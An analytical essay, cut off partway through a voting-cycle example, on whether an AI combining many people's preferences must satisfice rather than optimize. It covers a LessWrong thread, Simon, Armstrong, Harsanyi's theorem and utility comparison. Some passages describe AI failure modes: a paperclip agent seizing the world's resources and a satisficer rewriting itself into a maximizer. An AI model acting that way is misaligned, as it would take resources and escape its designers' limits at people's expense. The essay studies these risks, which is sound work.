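# Does combining many people's preferences turn an optimizer into a satisficer?

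## The dispute and the ideas it rests on

In decision theory, a maximizer (or optimizer) is an agent that chooses an option at least as good, by its own objective, as any other available. A satisficer accepts an option that meets some threshold, even if a better one is available. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisfice" to the subject in the 1950s to describe how people and firms mostly decide, which is to search until they find something acceptable. The difference is easy to see when one person is choosing a restaurant, since a maximizer would compare every restaurant on the street while a satisficer would take the first decent one.

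Choosing is harder for an agent that acts for many people at once, as a ministry does when it divides a budget and an AI system would if it managed resources for a whole population. People's wants conflict, resources are limited, and someone has to decide how much each person's wants count. On one view, such an agent cannot optimize in any serious sense and has to settle for good enough. On the other, an agent that has combined everyone's preferences into a single standard may find that one option ranks highest, and can then choose it as any other maximizer would.

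### The exchange of December 2014

Both views appear, in a few lines each, in a reading group on *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about what could go wrong with machines much more capable than people. Katja Grace ran the group on the discussion forum LessWrong, whose *Reading Group* index dates the relevant post to 2 December.

That post, Grace's *Superintelligence 12* (2014), summarizes Bostrom on "malignant" failures, meaning those that involve human extinction. In one kind, an AI turns most of the world's resources into infrastructure for its goal. A modest goal doesn't prevent this. An agent that wants only to make ten paperclips can, after it seems to have made them, still do better by its own standard by becoming more certain that there are ten, so it never has a reason to stop. Grace contrasts this with a passage by the psychologist Steven Pinker, who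 thinks such stories project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He argues that being smart is different from wanting something.

In comments collected on LessWrong as *All of SteveG's Comments + Replies*, the user SteveG thought Pinker was part way to a legitimate point. SteveG questioned whether a mind should be designed around one mathematically optimal objective at all. People, SteveG argued, instead have a number of smaller goals (enough food, staying warm, avoiding pain, caring for family, helping friends) and don't rebalance them every moment. They eat enough and keep warm more or less automatically until some exception calls for thought. Merging even two measures, such as the risk and reward of an investment portfolio, takes a lot of work. SteveG concluded that a sensibly designed mind would not merge "orthogonal" measures, meaning those with no agreed rate of exchange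 between them.

A second user, Sebastian_Hagen, asked why, arguing that human minds are messy products of natural selection, whereas somebody who wrote a mind from scratch and understood what they were doing could give it a single utility function that worked well. SteveG answered that the perfect utility function is imaginary and mistaken from the moment of its creation. An intelligent machine would have to divide scarce resources among billions of people, some of whose wants are orthogonal to one another. SteveG wrote that this cannot be done perfectly, "only well enough", so the machine would satisfice, as people do.

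Hagen called this a strong claim and did not see why the mathematics would have to work out that way. Fully aggregated preferences might still leave one best solution, and then it would make sense to choose it. If several solutions were equally good, the optimizer would need a way to break the tie, but it would still be a maximizer. Elsewhere in the thread, Hagen explained that the AI itself would do the aggregating, probably by something like coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought further. The programmers would not need to understand all the trade-offs, and probably couldn't.

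A third user, TRIZ-Ingenieur, sided with SteveG, arguing that matter, energy and time are limited, that a machine that always sought the maximum would never finish simulating, and that nobody would pay its electricity bill. TRIZ-Ingenieur also cited the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who recommends simple rules of thumb for diffuse problems with many unknowns and complex models for simple, well-defined ones.

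### The two arguments, premise by premise

SteveG's argument runs as follows, with the steps that the comment leaves unstated filled in.

1. An agent that serves billions of people has to allocate scarce resources among them.
2. Some of those people's wants are orthogonal to one another.
3. So no allocation serves everyone perfectly.
4. An agent that cannot do a job perfectly can only do it well enough.
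5. To do a job well enough is to satisfice.
6. Therefore an agent that serves billions of people satisfices, however intelligent it is.

Hagen's goes like this.

1. An agent can combine the preferences of many people fully, into one objective.
2. One option might then beat all the others by that objective.
3. If one does, it makes sense for the agent to take it.
4. If several options tie for the top place, the agent needs a rule for picking among them, and a rule of that sort does not lower its standard.
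5. Therefore the task of serving people with conflicting wants does not, by itself, turn a maximizer into a satisficer.

The first argument is weak where it moves from step 4 to step 5, because "well enough" has two senses. It can mean "less than perfectly" or "up to some threshold, which may lie below the best available". Step 4 is true only in the first sense, but step 5 requires the second. The first doesn't imply the second, because an agent may do a job imperfectly and still do it as well as anyone could.

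But I think SteveG could have made more use of Premise 2. Hagen's reply assumes that the aggregation is already complete. If some wants really have no rate of exchange, it is not obvious that anyone can complete it without inventing a rate, and Hagen offers no method for finding one. Hagen also claims only that there *might* be a best solution. This is enough to refute the claim that an agent in this position could never have a best option, but it does not show that a real agent serving real people will have one.

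### Utility, aggregation and order

Both arguments lean on a handful of ideas from economics and decision theory.

Utility is a number assigned to an outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the numbers 10, 6 and 0 represent that ranking, and so do 3, 2 and 1.

The sizes of the gaps between utilities matter once outcomes are uncertain. Expected utility is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a faulty drinks machine gives this person tea half the time and water otherwise. With utilities of 10, 6 and 0 for tea, coffee and water, the machine has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so a certain coffee at 6 is better. If the machine gave tea seven times in ten, its expected utility would be 7, and it would be better than the coffee. With utilities of 3,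 2 and 1, the half-and-half machine would be exactly as good as the coffee, so the two sets of numbers now describe people with different preferences. If the paperclip agent has a utility of 1 when ten paperclips exist and 0 when they don't, its expected utility is the probability that they exist. Raising that probability from 0.999 to 0.9999 is therefore a gain, and the objective doesn't penalize anything the agent does to achieve it.

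Aggregation is any procedure that takes the preferences of several people and returns one standard for the group. The most common is the weighted sum, which multiplies each person's utility by a weight and adds the results. For example, two residents must choose between a garden and a car park on a vacant plot. The first gives the garden 8 and the car park 2, and the second gives the garden 3 and the car park 7. With equal weights, the garden wins by 11 to 9. Doubling both of the second resident's numbers doesn't change her own choices, since 14 is still more than 6, but the car park now wins by 16 to 14. An observer can't tell from her choices alone which pair of numbers is right, so somebody has to decide how her scale compares with her neighbour's, and in this case that decision determines what gets built.

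A ranking is a complete ordering if, of any two options, one is better or they are exactly equal. Finishing times in a race give a complete ordering of the runners. Suppose a tenant is choosing between two flats, one at £900 a month with a fifty-minute commute and the other at £1,100 with a twenty-minute commute. If she values each minute saved at £5 a month, the thirty minutes are worth £150, less than the extra £200 in rent, so the cheaper flat is better for her. If she values each minute at £10, they are worth £300, and the nearer flat is better. If she has no rate for trading money against time, neither flat is better and they aren't exactly equal either, so her ranking is incomplete.

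Much of Hagen's case depends on the combined objective having no such gaps, and formal treatments often assume this from the start. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about combining human preferences for an AI, begins from three axioms. The first is that every person, and the AI too, is rational in the sense of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose conditions include a complete ordering. The second is that whenever every person prefers A to B, the AI does as well, and the third is that at least one such pair of choices exists. The post also assumes a fixed population with fixed preferences. These may be reasonable requirements for an AI, but someone who shares SteveG's doubts will object to the first axiom, because it assumes the AI has a complete ordering before any preferences are combined.

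Dominance requires much less. An option is dominated if another is at least as good for everyone and better for at least one person. Suppose three people share 100 units of a resource, and each wants more than they are getting. A division of 40, 40 and 20 dominates one of 40, 40 and 10, which leaves ten units unused, and we can establish this without comparing one person's gains with another's. The second axiom above does not cover this case because it applies only where everyone prefers the change, and the first two people are indifferent. But dominance cannot rank 40, 40 and 20 against 50, 30 and 20, because switching between them benefits one of the first two people and harms the other.

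### A perfect outcome and a best one

Suppose now that each of the three people needs 60 units. Together they need 180, but there are still only 100. Even two of them would need 120, so no division can satisfy more than one person. Step 3 of SteveG's argument describes the same situation with billions of people instead of three.

Whether a best division exists is a separate question that depends on the objective. The table scores three divisions by three standards. A person's shortfall is how far their share falls below 60. Squaring the shortfalls before adding them makes one large shortfall count for more than several small ones with the same total.

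| Division | People whose need is met | Smallest share | Sum of squared shortfalls (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 40, 0 | 1 | 0 | 4,000 |
| 60, 20, 20 | 1 | 20 | 3,200 |
| 33⅓ each | 0 | 33⅓ | 2,133 |
| Perfect outcome (unavailable) | 3 | 60 | 0 |

An equal split is the best of all the ways to divide 100 units, whether we judge by the smallest share or by the squared shortfalls. If we instead count the people whose need is met, the first two divisions tie for best with every other division that gives somebody 60. Scarcity alone therefore does not remove the best option. Each standard still has at least one, although its score is well short of the perfect score in the bottom row.

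Scarcity doesn't favour satisficing either. If a satisficer required 60 units for everyone, no division would qualify. It would have to lower its threshold, and the shortage doesn't determine how far. At a threshold of 20 units each, it could accept a division of 60, 20 and 20. At 33⅓ each, only the equal split would pass, so it would choose the same division as a maximizer of the smallest share.

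The table doesn't determine which of its columns to use. Someone who counts the people whose needs are met will want one person to get 60 units, while someone who looks at the smallest share will want the equal split. If nobody can say how to trade off these two standards, the agent has a best option under each but no way to rank those two options. In this case, orthogonal wants could turn an optimizer into a satisficer, which scarcity can't do.

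### Three readings of "must"

The claim that an agent serving many people must satisfice can mean at least three things, and the comments in *Superintelligence 12* give some support to each.

The claim may mean that no best option exists. SteveG's remark that the perfect utility function is an "impossible construction" suggests this reading, as does the talk of orthogonal wants. The claim is then about the structure of the objective, so more computing power would not affect it. Defending it requires showing that the combined ranking has gaps that matter, or that it lacks a top option for some other reason. Hagen's reply addresses this reading and succeeds against the version that rests on scarcity alone.

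Or it may mean that the best option exists but would take too much time or energy to find. This is TRIZ-Ingenieur's complaint about the electricity bill, and SteveG similarly warns of "analysis paralysis". Hagen could accept this without giving up any premise, since a best division of resources among billions of people might exist even if no machine could compute it. How much the time and energy matter depends on how capable the machine is and how much a longer search would improve the result.

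The remaining reading is that the agent *ought* not to seek the best option, even when one exists and the agent can easily find it. If the utility function is "mistaken from the moment it is created", then the option it ranks highest may be a poor one for the people it is meant to serve. If the third person in the example had really needed only 20 units, the equal split would give that person more than enough and leave the other two with a larger shortfall than necessary, even though the agent had optimized its recorded objective perfectly. TRIZ-Ingenieur adds that with very capable AI there might be only one try, which makes such a mistake more serious. Hagen's answer was the earlier remark about a designer who writes a mind from scratch while understanding what they are doing. That answer depends heavily on the designer's understanding, a condition the thread never discusses.

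## What separates a satisficer from a maximizer

The word "satisficer" covers at least four kinds of agent, though SteveG and Hagen both write as though it named only one. Two of the four are maximizers in exactly Hagen's sense. So whether serving many people turns an optimizer into a satisficer depends partly on which kind we mean.

### Four agents

Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, imagines someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. If offers arrive one at a time and the seller has to accept or refuse each before the next comes in, the seller accepts the first offer of at least $15,000. Simon expects the objection that although $16,000 and $25,000 may both be very satisfactory, a rational seller would prefer $25,000. One of his answers is that the seller may never have both offers at the same time.

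An agent like this, a *searcher*, examines options in some order and takes the first whose value reaches its threshold. If an option could have several outcomes, Simon's rule is to accept it only if all of them are satisfactory. If no option passes, the searcher lowers its threshold or looks for options it hadn't considered. It raises the threshold if acceptable options are easy to find.

Simon argued that the rule saves an enormous amount of work. He estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, can be played in about 10²⁴ ways. When he looked for a move that led to a clearly won position, rather than the best move, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each of the two positions he tried.

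An *expectation satisficer* accepts any option whose expected utility reaches its threshold. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong (2011) gives the example of an agent whose utility is the number of paperclips it makes and whose threshold is nine. The agent is satisfied once it is 90% sure that it has made ten, because 0.9 × 10 = 9.

A *capped maximizer* has a utility that stops rising at some level. With a cap of nine, nine paperclips and nine thousand are equally good. The agent picks the option with the highest expected value of min(clips, 9), the smaller of nine and the number of clips.

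A *chance maximizer* picks the option most likely to reach the threshold. A commenter under Armstrong's post gave it the same kind of utility as the ten-paperclip agent, 1 for an outcome that reaches the threshold and 0 for one that doesn't. *Simon's bounded rationality* (Giarlotta and Petralia, 2024) describes a more elaborate version by Castagnoli and LiCalzi, who rank options by their chance of beating a random benchmark.

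### The nine-paperclip example

Suppose an agent can choose one of six options. Its utility is the number of paperclips, and both the threshold and the cap are nine.

| Option | Expected clips | Expected value of min(clips, 9) | Chance of nine or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight clips for certain | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Nine clips for certain | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Twenty clips for certain | 20 | 9 | 1 |
| 9-in-10 chance of ten clips, otherwise none | 9 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
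| 1-in-2 chance of nine clips, otherwise none | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 1-in-1,000 chance of 10,000 clips, otherwise none | 10 | 0.009 | 0.001 |

An ordinary maximizer takes the twenty clips. The expectation satisficer may take any of the four options that score at least 9 in the first column of numbers, including the long shot in the bottom row, which nearly always produces no paperclips. The capped maximizer values the long shot at only 0.001 × 9 = 0.009. Both the capped maximizer and the chance maximizer will take either the guaranteed nine clips or the guaranteed twenty, with no preference between them. Simon's searcher also accepts only these two options, because every other option could leave it with fewer than nine clips, and it takes whichever it examines first.

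If only the eight certain clips, the even chance of nine and the long shot are available, the four agents each behave differently. The expectation satisficer has to take the long shot, because nothing else has an expectation of nine or more. The capped maximizer takes the eight clips. The chance maximizer takes the even chance of nine, because it values eight clips no more than none. The searcher finds nothing acceptable, so it looks for more options or lowers its threshold.

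Another commenter under Armstrong's post drew the same contrast with a far more extreme gamble, a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, and pointed out that min(E[clips], 9) differs from E[min(clips, 9)], where E is the expected value. The expectation satisficer averages the outcomes and then compares the average with nine, so one huge outcome can raise an option's average to the threshold. The capped maximizer cuts each outcome down to nine before averaging, which prevents this.

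The expectation satisficer also differs from an expected-utility maximizer that gets no extra utility from clips beyond the ninth. The satisficer accepts nine clips for certain, and it also accepts twenty for certain. If the two had equal utility, a coin flip for nine clips would be as good as a coin flip for twenty. But the satisficer rejects the flip for nine, which has an expectation of 4.5 clips, and accepts the flip for twenty, which has an expectation of 10. No assignment of utilities to numbers of clips produces this pattern.

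The capped maximizer and the chance maximizer never have a reason to stop checking their count, like the ten-paperclip agent in *Superintelligence 12*. Armstrong thought the expectation satisficer had an advantage because it would neither build paperclips endlessly nor obsessively count the ones it had. But his post goes on to argue that a self-improving satisficer would turn itself into a maximizer.

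### What the threshold leaves open

If an agent will accept any of four options, we don't yet know which one it will choose. Armstrong made this complaint in a March 2015 post listed on LessWrong's *Satisficer* page. He argued that people picture a satisficer as doing the minimum required to reach its goal, but that nobody has specified what "minimum required" means.

In Armstrong's example, the agent needs an expected utility of 0.5 and can reach it by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. It could press the button and stop, but it would also meet the threshold if it rewrote itself as a machine that only presses buttons. It could even turn itself into a maximizer of almost anything, as long as the button still got pressed, or send out a second agent to turn the universe into cream cheese and then press the button. Armstrong concluded that a designer who wants a satisficer to have little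 effect on the world has to build that in deliberately.

The complaint is most damaging to the expectation satisficer. The order in which a searcher examines its options determines its choice. In the house sale, that is the order in which the buyers arrive. But Simon also considered a chess player who finds a forced mate and plays it without looking for another. He admitted that it would be very hard to predict which mate the player would find, because there was no theory of the order in which people examine moves. An AI that thinks up its own plans is more like the chess player than the house seller. If it thought of the cream-cheese plan first and tested only the number of paperclips, it would stop there.

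The two maximizers are less likely to be indifferent between plans. They would be indifferent between nine certain clips and nine certain clips plus a universe of cream cheese, but exact ties like this are probably rare, as a commenter on the 2011 post noted of maximizers in general. Almost any difference between two plans would slightly alter the chance of success. This makes the agent's choice more definite, but not necessarily safer, because the plan that makes nine clips most certain might also use the most resources.

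A designer could add a rule that the agent take whichever passing option requires the least effort. That would settle the choice, except when options tie, but it would also make the agent an optimizer again, since it would be minimizing effort subject to a constraint.

### Is every satisficer a maximizer of something?

If so, SteveG's prediction that an intelligent machine would satisfice doesn't contradict Hagen. There is a proof, at least for searchers. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) describes an employer who interviews candidates in alphabetical order and hires the first who is good enough. If nobody is, she hires the last one.

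Say that her threshold is 70 and that Ana scores 60, Ben 75 and Cora 95. If all three apply, she hires Ben.

- From Ana and Ben, she hires Ben.
- From Ben and Cora, she hires Ben.
- From Ana and Cora, she hires Cora.

Someone who ranked the candidates Ben, Cora, Ana and always hired the highest-ranked applicant would make the same choice every time.

The general construction ranks the acceptable options at the top, in the order the searcher examines them, and the unacceptable ones below, in reverse order. The highest-ranked available option is then always the one the searcher takes, which is the first acceptable option if there is one and the last option on the list if not.

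The result is informative because many patterns of choice fit no ranking. With three options, there are 24 ways to assign a choice to every possible menu, and Osborne and Rubinstein note that only six come from a ranking. For example, no ranking fits a diner who orders the middle-priced of three wines but the cheaper of two. He picks the middle wine over the cheap one from the full list, but the cheap one over the middle one when the expensive wine runs out.

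But the result depends on requiring the chosen option to be the *unique* best. If ties were allowed, a ranking on which everything is equally good would fit any behaviour, so "maximizes something" would rule nothing out. The charge is weak against the expectation satisficer for a similar reason. We can describe it as maximizing min(E[clips], 9), but all passing options tie on that measure, so we can't use it to predict which one the satisficer takes.

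The proof also doesn't show that the employer maximizes by her own standard. She gave Cora 20 points more than Ben, but the ranking that reproduces her choices puts Ben on top, only because she interviews in alphabetical order. If she interviewed in reverse order, she would hire Cora, and we would need a different ranking to describe her choices, even though her opinion of the candidates hadn't changed. Whether an agent is a maximizer depends on how well it does by *its own* objective, and a ranking that someone else infers from its behaviour may not be that objective.

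Rubinstein and Salant (2006), in *A Model of Choice from Lists*, treat the order of the options as part of the choice problem. They give two axioms that characterize agents who always take either the first or the last optimal item on a list, according to some preference. A searcher with a fixed threshold fits this description whenever the list contains an acceptable item, provided we give it a preference with only two grades, acceptable and unacceptable. Such a preference describes the employer's choices fairly well, but it leaves out most of what she knows about the candidates.

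Something similar happens when agents learn about their options by trying them. In a multi-armed bandit problem, an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown rewards, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. Reverdy and colleagues (2015), in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, showed that several versions of the problem of performing above a threshold are equivalent to standard problems with maximizing objectives. Yet agents keep exploring their options forever under one objective and explore only a finite number of times under another. All these agents can correctly be called maximizers, but we can't tell from that whether they will ever stop exploring.

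An agent that serves many people should be judged by the combined objective. Suppose a ministry's software examines budgets in some order and adopts the first to score 90 out of 100 on that objective, when another available budget scores 95. The software has satisficed in the sense relevant to Hagen's argument. Some other ranking would put its choice first, but that doesn't help the people who would have been better off under the higher-scoring budget.

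Behaviour that looks like satisficing may be maximizing. A maximizer would also stop eating if more food had no value to it, so SteveG's point that people eat enough and then turn to something else doesn't show that they lack a single objective.

### Observable tests

To tell these agents apart, an observer needs independent evidence of how each one values its options, such as the employer's interview scores. The observer can then change the circumstances and see what the agent chooses.

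One test is to add a better option. Suppose Dev, who would score 99, also applies and is last in the alphabet. An employer who maximizes the score hires Dev, whereas the searcher still hires Ben. Dev has to come late in the order because both would hire him if he came first. This test doesn't distinguish a searcher from a capped maximizer, who might also see no value in a score above 75. To tell those two apart, the observer would need uncertain options like the ones in the paperclip example.

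People sometimes fail the test in a way that fits neither kind of agent. Osborne and Rubinstein report an online experiment in which about 1,300 participants answered each of two questions about cameras. The first offered camera A, with 6 megapixels and an average rating of 9.1, and camera B, with 9 megapixels and a rating of 8.3, and 48% chose A. The second added camera C, which was worse than B on both counts. Only 2% chose C, but A's share fell to 30% and B's rose from 52% to 68%. Neither a maximizer with fixed preferences nor a searcher with a fixed threshold and order would switch from A to B because C had become available.

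One test is to change the order of search. If Cora's interview comes before Ben's, the satisficer hires Cora. A maximizer who interviews everyone is unaffected unless two candidates tie. Salant provides some theory behind this test in *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality*. He measures a choice rule's complexity by the number of internal states a simple machine needs to carry it out. He proves that any rule simpler than utility maximization produces framing effects, meaning the choice depends on how the options are presented. He also proves that the best trade-off between utility and simplicity is a form of satisficing that depends on the agent's history.

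Salant and Marc Meredith found that candidates listed first on the ballot in California local elections won more often than expected if order made no difference. Satisficing voters could produce this pattern, but so could voters who assume that the first candidate is the most important.

A maximizer and a satisficer can respond differently when searching becomes easier. Suppose the employer has interviewed Ben, who scored 75, and can still come back to him. The next candidate is equally likely to score 55, 75 or 95, so another interview has a one-in-three chance of improving on Ben by 20 points, an expected gain of about 6.7. If doing the interview is as bad for her as losing 10 points, a maximizer who takes this into account stops at Ben, and so does a satisficer with a threshold of 70. If it is only as bad as losing 5 points, the maximizer carries on but the satisficer still stops.

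Without a change of this kind, the two can be impossible to tell apart, because a maximizer may use a threshold too. In an appendix, Simon works out the acceptance price that maximizes the expected price of the house. On any given day, it equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing today and setting the best acceptance prices from then on. Suppose the seller must sell by the end of tomorrow and expects one offer that day, equally likely to be $12,000 or $20,000. The best threshold for today is $16,000. Someone who sees the seller accept $20,000 today can't tell whether the seller calculated that threshold or based it on a feeling about what a house should fetch. But if tomorrow's higher possible offer were $40,000, the expected price would rise to $26,000. The maximizer would then refuse $20,000 today, while a seller with a fixed threshold of $16,000 would accept it.

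These last two tests work best when the searcher's threshold is fixed. Simon's searcher raises its threshold when it finds good options easily, so it too may search longer when searching takes less effort, though only after some experience of the new conditions. Giarlotta and Petralia warn that "satisficing" depends so much on context that its testable implications may be unclear. An observer who chooses the threshold after the search can explain almost any stopping point, so the prediction must be made before the search begins.

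## When combining preferences leaves a best option

Hagen's argument begins with an agent that has combined many people's preferences into one objective, by which one option might beat all the others. The best-known result about such objectives comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who showed in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) that under a few assumptions about rationality, the combined objective has to be a weighted sum. This helps Hagen, because a weighted sum lets us compare any two options, and in any finite list at least one option gets the highest score. But Harsanyi's result doesn't tell us which weights to use, and some other ways of combining preferences leave no best option.

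### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem concerns a planner who ranks lotteries on behalf of a group. A lottery is any set of outcomes with a probability for each. The theorem has three assumptions.

- Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, using some utility function uᵢ.
- The planner also ranks lotteries by expected utility, using some function u.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the planner is too. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

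Mongin (1994) writes the conclusion as u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b, where the a's are the weights and b is a constant that does not affect any choice.

The proof starts by listing the expected utilities that a lottery gives the members of the group. If two lotteries have the same list, everyone is indifferent between them, so the planner is too. The planner's valuation is therefore a function f of the list. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries with lists x and y, each person's expected utility is halfway between what the two lotteries give them, so the new list is the midpoint of x and y. The planner also uses expected utility, so f at this midpoint must be halfway between f(x) and f(y). The same reasoning covers biased coins, so f(px + (1 − p)y) = pf(x) + (1 − p)f(y) for any probability p. A function with this property has a graph that doesn't curve, so it must be a weighted sum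 of the members' expected utilities plus a constant.

Harsanyi's 1955 paper used the indifference condition, as *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* points out. That condition alone allows negative weights, since a planner who always wanted the opposite of what people want would satisfy it. *Aggregating extended preferences* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) states the theorem with a stronger condition, which rules out such a planner by also requiring the planner to prefer any lottery that is better for someone and worse for nobody.

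The assumptions exclude more than they seem to. For example, they exclude a planner who maximizes the smaller of two people's utilities. This planner might face three outcomes with utilities (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½). A coin toss between the two unequal outcomes gives each person an expected utility of ½, so both are indifferent between the toss and the equal outcome. But the planner values the equal outcome at ½ and the toss at 0, because one person ends up with 0 however the coin lands. This preference for the equal outcome violates Pareto indifference.

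*Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* calls the intuition that an AI's objective needs a term for equality "untrustworthy" and advises giving it up wherever it conflicts with the axioms. A defender of equality could just as well give up Pareto indifference. It isn't obviously irrational to think that giving two people half each for certain is better than a coin toss that leaves one of them with nothing, even if both are indifferent between the two options beforehand.

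Sen, another economist, objected that Harsanyi's results were "representation theorems" with little ethical import, according to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*. A comment under the forum post *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism* explains that the utilities in Harsanyi's theorems describe how people choose between lotteries, and that Harsanyi did not connect them with well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin reply by starting from a utilitarian ranking that scores riskless options by the sum of individual utilities. They then prove that any observer who obeys Harsanyi's conditions must use a weighted version of that sum.

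Even if Sen is right and Hagen is wrong, a weighted sum still has a top option, because that doesn't depend on whether it adds up the right quantities. But the top option may then not be the one that does people the most good, which gives the agent less reason to choose it.

SteveG's side can still object that the planner may not rank every pair of lotteries. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon generalize Harsanyi's theorem to such planners in *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*. If the planner does rank every pair, any weighted sum of people's utilities with positive weights meets Harsanyi's conditions, so the difficulty is choosing among infinitely many possible objectives.

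### How the choice depends on the weights

A geometric argument leads to weighted sums without assuming that the planner has preferences. Plot each option as a point whose coordinates are two people's utilities. Suppose the achievable points form a convex set, meaning that every point on the straight line between two achievable points is also achievable. Lotteries guarantee this, since a coin toss between two options gives expected utilities halfway between theirs.

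If P is an achievable point on the frontier, no other achievable point is better for both people. The points that would be better for both fill the quadrant above and to the right of P. This quadrant and the achievable set are both convex and don't overlap, so a straight line through P separates them. The line can't slope upwards, or it would cut into the quadrant. So its equation is w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ = c, where neither weight is negative. Every achievable point lies on the line or below it, so none has a higher weighted sum than P. For larger groups, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent replaces the line.

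Every point on the frontier is therefore best under some weights. Suppose the two people's utilities are (9, 1) for option A, (6, 6) for B and (1, 9) for C.

| Option | Equal weights | Weights of 3:1 | Weights of 1:3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (9, 1) | 10 | 28 | 12 |
| B (6, 6) | 12 | 24 | 24 |
| C (1, 9) | 10 | 12 | 28 |

With equal weights, the agent chooses B. If the first person's preferences count three times as much as the second's, it chooses A, and if the weights are reversed, it chooses C. B is the only best option as long as each weight is less than five-thirds of the other. Hagen is right that each column has a best option, but two planners who disagree about the weights may disagree about which option is best.

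Convexity is essential here. Suppose B is replaced by a weaker compromise, D, worth 4 to each person. Neither A nor C dominates D, yet no weights make D the best of the three. D beats A only if the second person's weight is more than five-thirds of the first's, and it beats C only if the first person's weight is more than five-thirds of the second's, so it can't beat both. If the agent can toss a coin between A and C, each person gets an expected utility of 5, and the toss dominates D. If it can't, or if people care about how equal the final result is, D may be a sensible choice even though it never has the highest weighted sum.

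The geometry doesn't show that an agent used any weights to choose B. Like the employer who hired the first good candidate, it might have chosen B because B came first on a list.

### Comparing one person's utility with another's

As in the choice between the garden and the car park, we need to know how two people's scales compare before we can use equal weights to find the best option. If we triple the second person's utilities here, C beats B by 28 to 24 with equal weights.

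People have long disputed whether a correct scale exists. The economist Kenneth Arrow wrote that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces to neoclassical economics. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng acknowledges that many modern economists still reject such comparisons. He defends them, partly because questions about equality and distribution can't be answered without them. He draws on Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice, which would serve as a common unit if everyone's counted equally.

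Everyday judgements support Ng's view. Greaves and Lederman observe that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave, and that the difference in well-being between them was larger than the difference between a child with an extra scoop of ice cream and one without. But if well-being consists in getting what one prefers, it is hard to explain what makes these comparisons true. Agnes's and Brandon's preferences each rank situations for the person who holds them, but we can't tell from either ranking whether Agnes is better off than Brandon.

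Harsanyi's solution was to use preferences that compare living one person's life with living another's. For example, Agnes may prefer being herself, eating meat, to being Brandon, eating meat. If everyone had the same preferences of this kind, we could use them to judge who is better off. But Greaves and Lederman argue that people may well differ, in which case somebody has to combine their opinions about who is better off before combining anything else. If we accept only the comparisons that everyone agrees on, very few will be left.

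A more practical method is to put everybody on the same scale by convention, for instance by setting each person's worst option to 0 and best to 1. In the example, A, B and C then become (1, 0), (0.625, 0.625) and (0, 1), and B wins. But suppose somebody adds a fourth option that nobody wants, worth 1 to the first person and −31 to the second before rescaling. This stretches the second person's scale, so that A, B and C are now worth 0.8, 0.925 and 1 to that person. The totals become 1.8 for A, 1.55 for B and 1 for C, so the agent switches from B to A because of an option it would never choose.

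The convention may also be unfair. The *Social Choice Theory* entry mentions the worry that the convention treats a modest person on a cheap diet as no better or worse off than someone who is satisfied only by caviar.

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people from academic communities to compare pairs of hypothetical results for the US heart transplant system. Each result had six measures, including the years of life gained per donor heart, the share of waiting patients who survive a year, and the transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged areas. An algorithm estimated how much weight each respondent gave each measure after about 40 questions on average.

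The researchers then averaged the weights, which gave 0.37 for years of life, 0.28 for survival on the waiting list, and only 0.04 for the distance a heart travels. Individual weights varied considerably, with a standard deviation of 0.20 for waiting-list survival. The team trained an allocation policy on the combined objective and tested it in a simulation based on records from April to December 2019. The policy achieved 95% of the score of an allocation calculated with full hindsight, compared with 66% for the current US policy.

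This is close to what Hagen described, an agent that merges conflicting priorities into one number and then makes that number nearly as high as possible. But multiplying all six of a person's weights by ten wouldn't change any of that person's answers, so someone has to choose a scale for each person's weights before averaging them. In their appendix, the researchers average weights whose squares add up to 1. They mention that the weights themselves could add up to 1 instead, as long as everyone's are scaled the same way.

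The choice between these ways of scaling weights can change which policy the average favors, even though it doesn't change any single respondent's ranking. Suppose there are two measures, and one respondent cares solely about the first while another cares equally about both. If weights must add up to 1, the respondents have (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), and the average is (0.75, 0.25). If the squares must add up to 1, the second respondent has (0.71, 0.71), and the average is about (0.85, 0.35). Suppose also that one policy improves the first measure by 10 points and another improves the second by 27. With the first average, the first policy scores higher, by 7.5 to about 6.8. With the second average, the second policy scores higher, by about 9.5 to 8.5.

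Neither convention measures how much a respondent has at stake. The respondents in this study were also academics, who may not share patients' priorities. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, think the public should decide how much each group of stakeholders counts, perhaps through a council that takes advice from experts. That could make the weights more legitimate, but the council's members would still need some way to combine their own opinions.

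### Voting cycles and Arrow's theorem

One way to avoid comparing utilities is to use only rankings and let the majority decide between each pair of options. In the eighteenth century, Nicolas de Condorcet found the flaw in this method. Suppose three residents rank a park, a library and a pool.

- The first prefers the park to the library and the library to the pool.
- The second prefers the library to the pool and the pool to the park.
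- The third prefers the pool to the park and the park to the library.

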